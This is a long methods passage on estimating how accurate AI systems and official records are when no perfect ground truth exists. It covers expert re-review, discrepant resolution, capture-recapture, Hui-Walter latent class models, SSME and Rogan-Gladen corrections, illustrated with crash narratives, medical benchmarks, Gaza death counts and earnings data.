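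| Model | Agreement with coded label | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT sentence embeddings | 83.0% | 81.6% | 0.41 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 81.4% | 89.8% | 0.67 |
| BERT zero-shot | 58.4% | 89.8% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus | 79.0% | 93.9% | 0.81 |

The models that agreed most with the coded labels tended to agree least with the experts. One reason may be that the model that agreed most with the codes relied heavily on the word "intersection". In one account, a car was slowing to turn when another hit it from behind and pushed it into the intersection. The model classified this as an intersection crash, but all the experts disagreed because the impact happened before the car reached the intersection.

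The evidence for this pattern is weak. The gap between 81.6% and 89.8% amounts to about four accounts. Pairs of experts agreed on only about 62.5% of accounts, and the paper reports four kappas for expert agreement, from 0.20 to 0.58. The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. Excluding ties, the experts' majority view matched the coded label 61% of the time. If Claude matched that majority on 94% of the same accounts, it could match the code on little more than 70% of them, not the 79% reported. The figures may come from different sets of accounts.

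In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives*, Bhagat, Shihab and Wood (2025) had experts classify 100 crash narratives on which at least one model disagreed with the official code. The experts saw neither the codes nor the models' answers. Of the five models, ALBERT agreed most with the codes across the test data (88%), and it also agreed most with every expert on the sample (61–73%). XGBoost agreed with the codes almost as often (87%) but agreed with the experts on only 31–40% of the sample. A model's agreement with the official labels is therefore a poor guide to its agreement with experts.

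Pairs of experts agreed on 60–74% of these accounts, with kappas from 0.28 to 0.50. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary crashes, because the researchers picked disputed ones. The experts also had weaker evidence than the officer, who had usually been at the scene. They saw only the written account, which averaged 38 words in the 50-account study, so there is no strong reason to believe them over the officer when they disagree with the code. Map coordinates or a diagram of the scene would be better evidence. In the 100-account study, agreement on ambiguous accounts rose from 58% to 72% after experts received text that the researchers' software had processed. The experts may have understood the accounts better, or they may all have followed the same hints.

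Knowing why reviewers disagree helps the evaluator decide what to do about it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in labels into four sources. The table applies these sources to the crash accounts, using invented examples.

| Source | Crash example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Instance difficulty | The account omits the distance to the intersection | Get better evidence |
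| Annotator bias | One expert counts any crash near a junction | Train experts on shared examples |
| Situational noise | A tired expert misreads an account | Repeat some judgments weeks later |
| Relational alignment | Two experts go by the point of impact, and two by where the cars stopped | Define the target more precisely |

Relational alignment means that some pairs of reviewers consistently interpret items the same way. If this alignment is strong, the framework treats each reviewer as having their own truth, and a majority vote hides real differences between reviewers. If difficult items cause most of the disagreement, assuming a single shared truth is reasonable.

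Chew and colleagues tested this on 500 items where four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, then re-judged everyone's answers two months later. They concluded that individual truths described the data better, but the results are mixed by their own criterion, which requires variation between labellers and between particular pairs to be much larger than variation between items. The variances were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs, compared with 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, came from how strictly each person judged the answers, which could be bias. Four people are also too few to estimate differences between people precisely.

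In a crash record, the question "did this crash injure someone?" plausibly has a single true answer, but "was it related to an intersection?" is less likely to have one. To tell the sources of disagreement apart, the evaluator needs several reviewers to judge the same records, and to judge some of them twice. Splitting the records between reviewers takes less work, but then the evaluator can't tell whether a reviewer was strict or had a difficult batch.

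### Re-checking with language models

Language models can re-check far more records than experts can. The MedCalc-Bench audit used them to decide which answers physicians should see. GPT-4 had extracted the facts for the answer key from patient notes, and scripts had calculated the scores, so the key was not an official record.

Ye and colleagues first ran another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, five times on each of the 1,047 test answers, giving it the answer and its derivation. At least four of the five runs marked the answer wrong for 279 items (26.6%). The researchers then had the model calculate each score without seeing the existing answer. Its runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and for another 66 the model found that the notes did not allow a calculation. Together these are 27.3% of the test set. The similarity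 of the two percentages is weak confirmation because the same model produced both and could repeat its own misunderstandings.

Three physicians then calculated 50 of the 286 disputed scores, with one physician per item. The original answer was right on 10 and the new one on 37. This is good evidence that the new answers are better where the two differ, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that at least 27% of the original answers are probably wrong. If the original answers were wrong at the same rate (40 in 50) across all 286 items, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true share of the 286 could be lower, because the researchers had ranked the items by how much the answers differed and sampled from that ranking.

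The physicians did not re-check the other 761 items. To extend the results to the whole test set, the researchers treat the original and new answers to all of these items as nearly identical, although 160 had no new answer. Re-checking a random sample of 50 from the 761 would have tested this assumption with little extra work. If physicians had found no errors in the sample, the error rate among the 761 would probably be below about 6%.

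Physicians' comments also showed that some items had no single right answer. For instance, a patient's opioid dose depends on which official guideline the calculation follows. One guideline multiplies high doses of methadone by 12, and a newer one by 4.7.

Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answer key, and the paper estimates that these scores were 16 to 23 points too low. Some of that gap may come from language models making the same mistakes as the model that wrote most of the new answers.

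### Re-checking only the disagreements

Re-checking only the records where the system and the label disagree, then recalculating the score, leaves their shared errors uncorrected. Diagnostic researchers call this tempting shortcut discrepant resolution. In the registry example, reviewers would re-check 911 people but not the other 9,089. They would find the 240 cases that the registry missed and the system flagged, but not the 60 that both missed. With the shared-miss system, reviewers would miss 270 cases.

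| | Independent errors | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 80% | 66% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Sensitivity after re-checking disagreements | 85.2% | 90.5% |

Even with perfect reviewers, both systems now look better than they are, and the worse one still scores higher. A ruling can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody checks the agreements for errors, so measured sensitivity and specificity can only rise or stay the same. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, from the FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, gives special attention to this practice and its problems.

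Re-checking only the people a system flags causes a similar problem. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes two studies of how well police officers recognise drug use. Only people who failed the officers' evaluation had a toxicology test, so a drug user who passed never counted as a miss, which inflates measured sensitivity.

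Reviewing disagreements still helps explain why a system and a registry differ. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports extra laboratory work on the disagreements but leaves the original scores unchanged. To recalculate the scores, an evaluator also has to re-check a random sample of the agreements and weight the results to represent all the agreements. The stratified plan for the registry includes 645 such re-checks, all of people whom neither the registry nor the system identified.

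## Estimating errors by comparing imperfect sources

For some targets, such as deaths in a war or illness in people who never see a doctor, nobody has better evidence than the official record. The evaluator may still have several flawed sources that cover the same people. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases appear on none of them. Latent class models use the pattern of agreement between sources to estimate each source's sensitivity and specificity. Both methods depend heavily on assumptions about how the sources' errors are related, which can rarely be checked from the data.

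### Counting the cases on no list

Suppose a hospital lists 600 deaths, the police list 500, and 300 names appear on both lists. The hospital recorded 300 of the 500 deaths on the police list, or 60%. If it recorded 60% of all deaths, its 600 names imply a total of 1,000. The two lists contain 800 different names, so about 200 deaths would be on neither. This calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap.

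Suppose that both lists tend to include the same people, such as those who die in cities, and share 400 names. The estimate falls to 750. If the true total is still 1,000, there are 300 deaths on neither list, but the estimate implies only 50. The estimate can also be too high. If the police mostly record people who die at the roadside and the hospital records those who die in its wards, the overlap might be only 200, and the estimate would rise to 1,500.

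*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) states four assumptions behind the formula: the population does not change between lists, everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list, the lists are independent, and nobody makes mistakes when matching names. According to a review cited in *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026), the assumptions of independence and equal chances fail most often.

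The two lists can be dependent even when the organisations never share information, because some deaths are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose that 500 people die in a city and 500 in the countryside. The hospital lists 80% of the city deaths and 40% of the rural ones, and the police list 70% and 30%. The lists again have 600 and 500 names, but they share 340 (280 from the city and 60 from the countryside), so the estimate is 882. Estimating the two areas separately gives 500 for each and the correct total of 1,000. This works only if the evaluator knows which characteristics affect the chance of being listed and has recorded them.

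Errors in the lists can also distort the estimate a great deal. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age* compared a hospital register in Freetown, Sierra Leone, with interviews in which relatives described how people had died. The register held 345 fatal strokes, and the plain formula gave an estimate of 3,251 for the true number. Allowing for matches that the researchers had missed because of differences in names reduced this to 1,806, and also allowing for wrong diagnoses in the interviews reduced it to 1,268. Together, these corrections raised the register's estimated completeness from 11% to 27%.

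The arithmetic is simple enough for readers to check if the matched and unmatched counts are published. In January 2026, *PLOS One* retracted a capture–recapture study of road deaths and injuries in Ethiopia. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the study's estimates could not be reproduced from its own counts.

In the registry example, an evaluator might compare the registry with a pharmacy's list of 500 people who take medicine for the condition, all of them true cases. If they were a fair sample of the town's cases, 350 of them would be in the registry, implying 1,000 cases in total and a record sensitivity of 70%. But people need to see a doctor to get a prescription, and the registry lists 700 of the 740 people with the condition who saw one. It would therefore share about 473 names with the pharmacy's list, and the estimate would be 740 cases. This leaves out the 260 people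 who never saw a doctor, as the specialists' re-reading of the medical files did. The registry's wrong entries raise the estimate instead. If the pharmacy's customers were a fair sample but the evaluator used all 790 registry names, the estimate would be 1,129.

### Three lists of deaths in Gaza

With three lists, an analyst can allow for some dependence between them. The lists give seven counts: three of people on exactly one list, three of people on exactly two, and one of people on all three. A model that allows every possible relationship between the lists has eight unknowns, so the analyst has to fix one. The usual choice is to assume "no highest-order interaction", which means that any two lists may be related, but the relationship must be equally strong among people on the third list and people not on it. The estimated number of people on no list is then the product of the three single-list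 counts and the all-three count, divided by the product of the three two-list counts.

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, applied this approach to deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Their three lists were the Palestinian Ministry of Health's hospital records, an online survey by the ministry, and obituaries on social media. Averaging several models, they estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's official count for the period was 37,877, which would mean it missed 41% of deaths.

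The three lists together name 29,271 people, and Dulce Rubio and colleagues publish the size of each group. Putting these counts into the three-list formula, without adjusting for age or sex, gives about 64,700 deaths, close to the published estimate. Using only two lists at a time gives very different estimates.

| Lists compared | Names shared | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records and ministry survey | 2,126 | 79,700 |
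| Hospital records and obituaries | 1,370 | 52,000 |
| Ministry survey and obituaries | 548 | 44,100 |

These estimates can't all be right, so at least some of the pairs are not independent. Hospital records and the survey have few names in common given their size, perhaps because families used the survey mainly to report deaths that hospitals had not recorded.

The three-list estimate still rests on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, object that two of the three lists came from the same ministry, and that the confidence intervals from plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Dulce Rubio and colleagues re-analysed the lists with a more flexible model and estimated 59,441 deaths (50,708 to 68,173). This is 57% above the official count, although they give the excess as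 about 26% in their abstract.

Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households, asking who had lived there before the war and what had happened to them. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, and the official figure for that period was 35% lower. The survey covers a longer period than the three-list estimate, and its teams could not enter the north or Rafah, so they relied on displaced people from those areas. They also could not interview households in which everyone had died. But these weaknesses have little to do with overlaps between lists, so the similar undercount is decent evidence that the three-list estimate is roughly right.

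### Two sources and two populations

Latent class models, unlike capture–recapture, do not require lists without false entries, because they estimate false positives as well as misses. The analyst treats each person's true status as hidden, or "latent", and looks for the prevalence and each source's sensitivity and specificity that best explain how often the sources agree.

Hui and Walter proposed the best-known design in 1980. It uses two tests and two populations with different prevalence. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the chance that both tests are positive as Se₁Se₂p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p), where p is the prevalence and Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity. The first term covers infected animals that both tests detect, and the second covers healthy animals that both wrongly flag. The other three combinations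 of test results have similar formulas.

The results of two imperfect tests on one population are not enough to determine the tests' error rates. Each person falls into one of four cells (both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, neither positive), and because the cells add up to a known total, they provide only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and one prevalence. If the tests work equally well in a second population, its results add three more numbers but only one more unknown, its prevalence, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns.

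The registry and the AI system can serve as the two tests. Suppose a neighbouring town also has 10,000 people, but 30% of them have the condition. With independent errors, the evaluator would see these counts:

| | Both positive | Registry only | System only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original town | 564.5 | 225.5 | 685.5 | 8,524.5 |
| Neighbouring town | 1,683.5 | 486.5 | 1,066.5 | 6,763.5 |

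The unknown prevalence is p in the original town and q in the neighbouring one. A source's Youden index is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. Between the two towns, each source's share of positives rises by (q − p) times its Youden index. The registry's share rises by 13.8 points, from 7.9% to 21.7%, and the system's by 15 points, from 12.5% to 27.5%. Within each town, both sources are positive together more often than expected by chance. The excess is p(1 − p) times the product of the two Youden indices in the original town, or 4.66% of people, and q(1 − q) times the same product in the neighbouring one, or 10.87%.

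Dividing each excess by the product of the two rises (0.138 × 0.15) cancels the Youden indices and leaves only the prevalences:

- p(1 − p) ÷ (q − p)² = 2.25
- q(1 − q) ÷ (q − p)² = 5.25

Two pairs of prevalences satisfy both equations: 10% and 30%, or 90% and 70%. The second pair would mean that the registry lists 1% of cases and 70% of healthy people, so the evaluator can discard it. The prevalences therefore differ by 20 points, and the registry's Youden index is 13.8 ÷ 20, or 0.69. Multiplying this index by the 10% prevalence gives 6.9%. The registry lists 7.9% of that town, so its false-positive rate is the remaining 1%. Its specificity is 99% and its sensitivity 70%. The same steps give 80% and 95% for the system, although nobody has checked anyone's true status.

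### What the design requires

The prevalences have to differ, because otherwise the rises are zero and the division fails, but sometimes they are too close. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasite test in African livestock, planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations. The two groups had similar observed prevalences, so the researchers merged them and relied on prior information about the accuracy of one of the tests.

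Each source must also have the same error rates in both populations. This is a strong assumption for official records. A town with more cases may have more doctors looking for them, which would raise the registry's sensitivity there.

The remaining assumption is conditional independence, and the shared-miss system, which finds few of the cases that the registry omits, shows what happens without it. If it behaves the same way in both towns, the same algebra gives these results:

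| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Registry sensitivity | 70% | 97.5% |
| System sensitivity | 66% | 90.3% |
| Prevalence, original town | 10% | 7.1% |
| Prevalence, neighbouring town | 30% | 21.4% |

Both specificity estimates are correct. The errors in the other estimates arise because the registry and the system both miss 27% of cases, and the calculation treats nearly all of these people as healthy. The estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, so the evaluator could not detect the errors from the data.

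Analysts can allow for dependence by adding one unknown for how often the sources err together on cases and another for non-cases. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of a disease of sheep and goats, did this for two blood tests that measure the same biological process. But the extra unknowns must be estimated from the same data. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, which compared two COVID-19 tests in three populations, had nine numbers from which to estimate seven unknowns if the tests err independently. Allowing for dependence raises the unknowns to nine, which leaves no numbers to spare.

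The nine numbers are not enough to determine the nine unknowns. The results in each population are a mixture of the results for cases and the results for non-cases. Without independence or some other restriction, the two can't be separated, however many populations are added. The analyst has to bring in outside information, usually as a prior distribution, which describes the plausible values of an unknown. The estimate then depends partly on that choice, so the evaluator should report how much it changes under other reasonable priors.

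Adding sources helps more than adding populations. Within a single population, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) counts seven numbers from three sources with yes-or-no answers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Four sources supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the six extra numbers make it possible to check whether the independence model fits. An evaluator can also repeat the estimate with different subsets of sources and see whether the results agree. According to the paper, passing these checks doesn't prove independence, since the sources in every subset could make the same mistakes.

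### From medical tests to AI systems

*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) applies the Hui–Walter design to AI by treating two classifiers as the two tests and two unlabelled datasets as the two populations. Trials have had mixed results. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) trained two models on different columns of a dataset to predict who earns over $50,000, then treated 10,771 women and 21,790 men as the two populations. The estimated share of high earners was accurate for men, and the interval for women missed the true share by only 0.007. On breast cancer data, the true prevalence fell outside the interval for both populations. Splitting people by sex also means assuming that the models are equally accurate for men and women, which an evaluator often wants to test.

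Independence is an even bigger difficulty. Developers train classifiers on similar data with similar methods, so the classifiers tend to find the same people hard. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, make this objection to the Dawid–Skene model, a standard latent class method for combining several annotators' answers. Their alternative, Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), uses a small number of trusted labels and doesn't require independence. It works in three steps:

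1. The evaluator runs all the classifiers on every example and records their scores. Each example becomes a point, with one coordinate per classifier. If the classifiers are any good, cases and non-cases form two overlapping clouds of points.
2. A mixture model estimates the shape of each cloud. It alternates between estimating how likely each unlabelled example is to belong to each cloud and redrawing the clouds to match, while the labelled examples stay in their known class.
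3. The evaluator draws a class for each unlabelled example according to its estimated probabilities, scores the classifiers against these classes and the known labels, and averages the results over many draws.

Because the model estimates how the classifiers' scores vary together within each cloud, it can represent classifiers that make similar mistakes.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME in healthcare, content moderation, molecular property prediction and text classification. On five yes-or-no tasks, with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, they compared its estimates of each classifier's performance with the performance measured on thousands of held-out labelled examples. Averaged over tasks and four measures of performance, SSME's error was 5.1 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone. According to the abstract, it was also 2.4 times smaller than the next best method's. But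 the results section gives 2.4 as the next best method's improvement over labels alone, which would make SSME's error about half that method's. SSME's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the closest competitor.

SSME's advantage shrinks with more labels. With 20 labels, its error in estimating accuracy was 5.6 times smaller than the error from using the labels alone, but with 100 labels it was only 1.6 times smaller. An evaluator who can get a few hundred good labels may therefore gain little from SSME.

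The labels also have to be correct. These experiments treated the dataset's own labels as the truth, including human annotators' judgments of which comments were "toxic". If an evaluator takes the 20 labels from a faulty registry, SSME will estimate agreement with the registry. The labels should instead come from a validation sample drawn at random from the same population as the unlabelled examples.

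A small set of correct labels may not reveal cases that all the sources miss. In the registry example, a random sample of 20 people from the town would include about two with the condition. There is roughly a 55% chance that neither is among the 27% of people with the condition whom both the registry and the shared-miss system overlook. If every classifier gives these overlooked people low scores, their scores will resemble those of healthy people, and the model will probably count most of them as healthy.

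### When the sources report numbers

Two sources seldom agree exactly about a quantity such as a person's annual pay, so official numbers need a different model. Researchers have often treated tax records as the truth and counted every difference as the survey respondent's mistake. Kapteyn and Ypma (2007) published a model for Swedish earnings that allowed for errors in both sources. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, applied it to 5,971 respondents to a 2011/12 UK household survey who had agreed to let officials link their answers to their employers' tax returns.

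The model divides people into groups, though the data don't show directly who belongs in which. A tax figure is either right or belongs to somebody else, because the link picked the wrong person. A survey figure is right, slightly wrong, or contains both a small error and a larger one. The larger errors might arise, for example, when the survey scaled up an untypical pay packet to a full year. The two possibilities for tax and three for the survey combine to give six groups. The analyst assumes that true earnings and each kind of error follow bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, then finds the group sizes and spreads that best fit the data.

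The model also needs some people whose figures are both right. Kapteyn and Ypma used the 14.8% of their sample whose two figures nearly matched. Jenkins and Rios-Avila tested how much this choice mattered by varying the permitted gap from zero to about 2.5%, which raised the share from 0.25% to 17%.

| | 0.25% assumed correct | 17% assumed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of tax earnings | 0.52 | 0.52 |
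| Reliability of survey earnings | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| People linked to the wrong tax record | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| Spread of ordinary survey errors | 0.104 | 0.150 |
| Spread of the larger survey errors | 0.571 | 0.754 |
| Correctly linked people with a larger survey error | 26% | 18% |

Reliability is the proportion of the variation in a measured number that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. It barely changes as the assumed share changes, and the survey is more reliable than the tax data at every assumed share. The estimated spread of the errors changes much more, rising by 44% for ordinary survey errors and 32% for the larger ones.

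The low figure for tax earnings, 0.52, comes from incorrect links between records. The model assumes that the tax data have no other errors, so the figure describes the linked file and is weak evidence about the tax authority's own records. An evaluator who links a system's inputs to official records by name, postcode and date of birth can introduce the same problem. Treating near-matches as correct is also questionable, because a respondent who reads from a payslip will repeat any payroll mistake that the employer also sent to the tax office.

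How much the assumed share matters depends on what the evaluator needs. A system that predicted everyone's true earnings perfectly would account for only about 52% of the variation in the linked tax figures, whichever share the evaluator assumed. But an evaluator who simulates how survey errors would affect a system's score would get noticeably different results with shares of 0.25% and 17%, and should report both.

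## Correcting accuracy scores when the record's error rates are known

Many official records hold a yes or a no, and for these a short calculation can convert a system's apparent score into its true score. The evaluator needs the record's sensitivity and specificity, from a validation sample or a comparison of several sources, and has to assume that the record's errors are independent of the system's. If the error rates or the assumption are wrong, the corrected score can be further from the truth than the original.

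### From apparent to true scores

Prevalence is the simplest thing to correct. Let p be the prevalence, s₁ the record sensitivity and s₀ the record specificity. The record lists a share s₁ of the true cases and a share 1 − s₀ of everyone else, so

P(listed) = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − s₀)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

p = [P(listed) − (1 − s₀)] ÷ (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

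In the registry example, 7.9% of the town is listed, s₁ is 70% and s₀ is 99%. The estimate is (7.9% − 1%) ÷ 0.69 = 10%, which is correct. The divisor, 0.69, is the registry's Youden index.

The correction for sensitivity takes one more step. If θ is the system's true sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, then

P(flagged) = pθ + (1 − p)f

and, because the two sets of errors are independent,

P(flagged and listed) = pθs₁ + (1 − p)f(1 − s₀)

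Multiplying the first equation by (1 − s₀) and subtracting it from the second removes f and leaves pθ(s₁ + s₀ − 1). The Rogan–Gladen formula shows that p(s₁ + s₀ − 1) equals P(listed) − (1 − s₀). Dividing one by the other leaves θ:

True sensitivity = [P(flagged and listed) − (1 − s₀) × P(flagged)] ÷ [P(listed) − (1 − s₀)]

With the registry's counts, this is (564.5 − 12.5) ÷ (790 − 100), or 552 ÷ 690, which is 80%. For specificity, the evaluator swaps positives for negatives and s₀ for s₁:

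True specificity = [P(not flagged, not listed) − (1 − s₁) × P(not flagged)] ÷ [P(not listed) − (1 − s₁)]

This gives (8,524.5 − 2,625) ÷ (9,210 − 3,000), or 95%. Dividing 552 by 0.69 gives 800 true cases among the 1,250 people flagged, a precision of 64%.

Gart and Buck published a version of this correction in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues another in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two are equivalent. In its simulations where the test's errors were independent of the reference's, the correction recovered the true scores whether the reference was better or worse than the test. When the reference was worse, samples below about 200 gave sensitivities that were slightly too high. Brenner's formula, which some published studies use instead, gave sensitivities more than 10 points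 too low.

### Small errors in the rates

The formula for sensitivity does not contain s₁, so the corrected sensitivity depends on how many healthy people the registry wrongly lists. The table shows how the corrected sensitivity changes if the evaluator uses the wrong value for record specificity. The true value is 99%.

| Assumed record specificity | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71.5% |
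| 99.5% | 75.4% |
| 99% | 80.0% |
| 98% | 91.4% |
| 97% | 107.6% |

A random re-check of 400 people would include about 360 healthy ones, of whom the registry wrongly lists three or four. That is too few to tell a specificity of 98% from 99.5%. Re-checking 200 of the 790 listed people would work much better, because about 23 of the 200 would be healthy. The evaluator could then put the corrected sensitivity between roughly 77% and 83%, before allowing for other sources of uncertainty.

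Results above 100% also occur in practice. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues re-analysed a study of two fluorescence devices for finding tooth decay, with visual inspection as the reference. For deep decay, which inspection found in about 5% of teeth, the corrected sensitivities were 104% and 109%. For early decay, the estimated prevalence was 120%. Inspection had marked 92% of teeth as decayed, which no real prevalence could produce with the assumed sensitivity of 80%. The share that a record lists must lie between 1 − s₀ and s₁, so an evaluator can check this before correcting anything. An impossible result may come from wrong error rates, dependent errors or a small sample, and the result alone doesn't show which.

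A plausible corrected result can depend just as heavily on the assumed error rates. Another study in the same paper evaluated a cell-sample test for precancerous changes of the anus, using a punch biopsy as the reference. The correction raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. It assumed that the biopsy had 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity, figures taken from a study of cervical biopsies. If the biopsy's true specificity were 95%, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%, and if it were 88%, the corrected sensitivity would be an impossible 106%. The published interval of 79% to 95% was calculated as if the borrowed rates were exact, so it is far too narrow.

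Borrowed error rates can also reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade other models' answers, where the grader serves as the faulty record. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one grader had a Youden index of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the better model look worse, with an interval that made the result seem reliable. In a simulation where the index was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one.

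Taking a registry's error rates from another region or an earlier year carries the same risk. The bias grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (s₁ + s₀ − 1), so a poor record needs more accurate error rates than a good one. Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. Where error rates vary from person to person, a single pair of rates may be wrong for everyone. *COMBO and COMMA* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2025) describes software that models sensitivity and specificity as functions of people's characteristics, and uses it to build and test a corrected pretrial risk score. The software needs no trusted labels, but its results depend on choosing the right characteristics.

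### When the system and the record share errors

Exact error rates don't help if the system and the record miss the same people. Applying the same formulas to the shared-miss system, with the correct s₁ and s₀, gives these results:

| | True | Apparent | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 66% | 80.3% | 90.3% |
| Specificity | 95% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Precision | 59.5% | 57.2% | 81.4% |

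All three corrected scores are further from the true values than the apparent scores are. For sensitivity, the formula removes the effect of healthy people listed in the registry, which leaves roughly the share of listed cases that the system finds (630 out of 700, or 90%). It then applies that share to the 300 omitted cases, in effect counting the system as finding about 270 of them when it found 30.

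If the system's errors are independent of the record's, the apparent sensitivity of any system that is better than guessing is too low or exactly right, so the formula can only raise it or leave it unchanged. When the system and the record tend to miss the same cases, the score is already too high, and the correction raises it further. In the registry example, the corrected score is less accurate than the uncorrected one if the system finds omitted cases less than about four-fifths as often as listed ones, which would be a fairly mild form of dependence.

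Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that every correction they tried performed poorly in simulations where the test's errors and the reference's errors were dependent. One simulation used a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity and a reference with 90% for both. The two were wrong together a little more often than by chance, so among cases both were positive 77% of the time, instead of the 72% expected if their errors were independent. At 30% prevalence, the test's apparent sensitivity would be about 82%, close to the true 80%, but the corrected figure would be 101%. Similarly, Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, cites a study of several labellers in which estimates that assumed independence became less reliable as the dependence between labellers grew.

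Systems trained on the record, like the Biobank models that learned from recorded diagnoses, are the most likely to have this problem. But a system can only learn errors that follow a pattern in its inputs. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the best spam filters make fewer errors than the user feedback they learn from. Random clerical errors probably do little harm to independence, while gaps in who gets noticed or reported probably do a lot.

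An evaluator can test for shared misses by re-checking a random sample of unlisted people. In the town, a sample of about 310 would turn up about ten cases the record missed. The system should have flagged around eight of them if the errors are independent, whereas the shared-miss system would have flagged one. If nobody can re-check unlisted people, the evaluator should drop the independence assumption and report a range of scores.

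### Counting pregnancies in crash reports

In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das used the Rogan–Gladen formula to count Texas crashes in which the police wrote that someone involved was pregnant. The state's crash form has no field for pregnancy, but officers sometimes mention it in their written accounts. A language model called Jev reads an account and returns the probability that it mentions a pregnant person. Jev is the faulty measure, and human readers are the trusted one.

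A keyword search for terms such as "pregnan" and "expecting" picked out 6,840 of the 5,018,079 usable accounts from 2017 to 2025. The model marked 5,333 of these as real mentions of pregnancy. Most of the rest used "expecting" to mean anticipating, as in a driver expecting traffic to stop.

Readers then checked a sample without seeing the model's answers. The model was confident about most accounts, so a simple random sample would have contained few difficult ones. The researchers therefore drew 60 of the 292 accounts with probabilities between 0.30 and 0.95, 100 of the 5,081 above that range and 25 of the 1,467 below it. They weighted each account by the number of accounts it represented, about 5 in the middle group and over 50 in the others. They excluded the accounts that readers could not settle, leaving 174. Among these, the model missed one pregnancy and had no false positives, for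 a weighted sensitivity of 99.9% and specificity of 100%.

Only 27 of the 174 accounts were true negatives, so the evidence for perfect specificity is weak. Even with no errors in those 27, the model's real false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%. The researchers therefore applied the formula only to the 6,840 accounts from the keyword search, about 78% of which are real mentions. In that group, a false-positive rate of 10% would lower the estimate by only about 170 crashes, or 3%. Among all five million accounts, where about one in a thousand mentions a pregnancy, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% would produce about 5,000 false mentions, nearly as many as the real ones. The corrected count would then depend almost entirely on the specificity, which a sample of this size could not measure precisely enough.

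The researchers separately estimated how many pregnancies the keyword search missed. They ran the model on 499,306 randomly chosen accounts that the search had not picked out, and it marked 45 as mentioning a pregnancy. Readers checked 42 of these and confirmed 14. Two-thirds of the checked positives were wrong, compared with none of the 146 in the first sample, because real mentions were so rare in this group. Scaled up to the state, the 14 confirmed mentions give an estimate of about 148 missed crashes.

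The model might also have missed pregnancies among the accounts the search did not pick out. Readers checked 1,446 of those accounts, concentrating on the ones the model had come closest to marking, and found no pregnancies, though they could not decide about one. If the model found only half of the pregnancies in this group, the total would rise to 5,615.

Adding the two parts gives 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. Using the measured rates directly in the formula would give about 20 more crashes. The published total is probably lower because the simulation used to calculate the interval allows for a specificity below 100%.

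This correction covers only the model's reading errors, because the human readers judged what the officer had written. From birth statistics, Rafe and Das estimate that about 129,000 pregnant drivers were in Texas crashes over the nine years. The officers' accounts mention about 3,600 of them, or 3%, so even a very accurate count of those mentions would miss most of the pregnant drivers.

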